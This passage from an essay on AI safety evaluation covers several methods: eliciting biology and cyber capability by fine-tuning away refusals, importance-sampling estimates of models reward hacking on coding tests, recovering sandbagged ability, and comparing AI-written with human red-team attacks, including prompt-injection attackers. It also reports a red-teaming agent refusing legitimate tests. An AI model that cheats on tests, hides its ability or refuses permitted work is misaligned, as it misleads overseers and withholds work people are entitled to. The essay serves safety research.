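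The biology version was trained to use a web browser, and on expert questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the team's own biology tests, by one point.

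The other version trained on 264 practice break-ins. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Like every model tested, it solved none of the larger simulated networks without hints. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

The original model had never refused the cyber exercises, so removing refusals couldn't help there. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time and giving up on promising ideas too early. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The same fine-tuning effort therefore revealed an ability in biology and a lack of skill in cyber.

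OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the maximum. They gave their agents fairly simple tools and didn't test whether more pretraining, including on text that OpenAI had filtered out, would raise the scores further.

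This approach is now common on a smaller scale. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely used way to recover hidden ability. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 as an agent used a version trained not to refuse. But fine-tuning is less useful for finding out what a model learned from a corpus, since training with rewards can build skills the corpus didn't supply.

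### Estimating how often rare reasoning occurs

A model may reason skilfully towards harm so rarely that such reasoning would never appear in ordinary samples. Importance sampling estimates how often it occurs by making it more common, then correcting the estimate for that increase. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried this on reward hacking in coding problems.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on cheating answers that came without any reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning for the same problems. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, let it continue, and recorded whether it cheated. Each success counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write that opening by itself:

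estimated rate = average of (1 if it cheated, otherwise 0) × p / q

Here p is the original model's probability of writing the opening, and q is the probability under the method that supplied it.

Imagine applying this to the vegetable show. A model begins by thinking about sabotage once in 10,000 attempts, and 30% of those attempts produce a workable plan, so the true rate from such openings is 3 in 100,000. The tester uses a prompt that produces this opening half the time. Out of 1,000 samples, 500 have the opening and 150 lead to workable plans. Each success has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

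150 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00003

This is correct for those openings, but there may be others. Suppose the model also begins once in 1,000 attempts with an innocent thought about how the judges inspect marrows, and half of these attempts end in a sabotage plan. The total rate is then 53 in 100,000. If the tester's prompt produces this opening only once in 100,000 samples, a run of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate about 18 times too low. In the rare run that includes this opening and where it leads to a plan, that one success has a weight of 100, and the estimate is nearly 190 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but most are too low.

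EleutherAI had much the same experience. The table compares its estimates with the rates it measured by brute force while training a model to cheat.

| Training checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The 140% estimate is impossible for a probability and shows how much a few heavily weighted samples can distort the result. The early estimates were too low because the model mostly cheated without planning to. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the cheating answers followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings about cheating missed most of the ways it happened.

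The trend was more useful, and correctly separated the kinds of cheating that later became common from those that didn't. But this was an easy test, since it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained to cheat from models trained on something else.

The same problem could affect estimates of malicious reasoning. A model might treat a harmful scheme as ordinary business, as Enron's traders did, and a tester who started every sample with a villain's thoughts would miss that kind of reasoning.

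### When AI writes the attacks

EleutherAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reasoning that would plausibly lead to cheating. The original model cheated 0.9% of the time when it continued from the first 100 words of Claude's reasoning, compared with 18.6% for reasoning from its own fine-tuned copy. Claude's style may explain part of the difference, but the result is a reason not to rely on one model to predict how another would reason when misbehaving.

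A red team that uses AI to invent attackers faces a similar risk, particularly if those attackers are stereotyped. Souly and colleagues found that model-written harmful requests were often repetitive, badly posed or not forbidden. One popular set of 520 requests included 24 for bomb-making instructions and another that seemed to assume eco-terrorists want to damage the environment. The *AgentHarm* team also found model-written tasks unrealistic and had people write them instead. Both findings date from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

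Recent role-play studies suggest that a simulated swindler might give up too soon or be too obviously greedy, so a defence that stopped it might not stop a real one. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models in story worlds and compared their choices with and without an assigned character. When the choices differed, the model tended to hold back where the character would have pressed on. *PersonaArena* (2026) found that models had more trouble playing ordinary, subtle people than dramatic roles, and that stronger models often exaggerated one trait.

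Training an attacking model with rewards makes it less dependent on such stereotypes, because it can keep any attack that works. But it may settle on a few successful attacks and neglect others. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many automated attacks as "strong but narrow", and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success. If real attackers use ten approaches and the automated attacker settles on two, developers could block both and still be exposed to the other eight.

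The attacking model may also refuse to run the tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one red-teaming agent sometimes rejected legitimate tests because the model behind it judged the aim harmful. Such refusals may leave the most important subjects with the least testing.

Direct comparisons don't consistently favour either people or machines. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reprints a review that summarises a study in which people attacked models protected by various defences. Against three of the defences, people succeeded 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the time, while several automated methods combined succeeded 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the time. The reviewer attributed part of people's advantage to multi-turn conversations, in which a person can adapt to each reply.

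Newer automated attackers have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model, trained through self-play, that substantially outperformed human red-teamers at hiding malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The comparison used one set of scenarios and, according to a footnote, doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. In Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, an AI system called ARTEMIS came second in a security test of a real organisation, ahead of 90% of the human participants. Both were technical contests, where success is fairly easy to check.

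*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such results are hard to compare. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant is a poor guide to what an expert could do. A program may also make thousands of times as many attempts as a person, so success per attempt is a misleading measure. For rare but serious harms, the best human attacker is more relevant than the average one.

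Human specialists can also recognise which attacks would do real harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that judging whether a result is harmful can take specialist knowledge. An experienced fraud investigator might notice that a polished message would alarm its intended victim, or that a dull one would work. NIST, the US standards agency, values human competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular targets.

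None of these comparisons tests whether a shortage of skilled malicious text causes AI red teams to miss attacks. To find out, researchers could give fraud investigators and an AI red team the same targets and working time, then have other specialists group the successful attacks without knowing who devised them. They could repeat the exercise with lawful persuasion, such as getting a reluctant customer to switch banks. If people found many approaches that the AI missed in fraud, but few in lawful persuasion, a gap in the training text would be a plausible explanation. Safety training could also explain that result, so the AI red team would have to use a model trained not to refuse.
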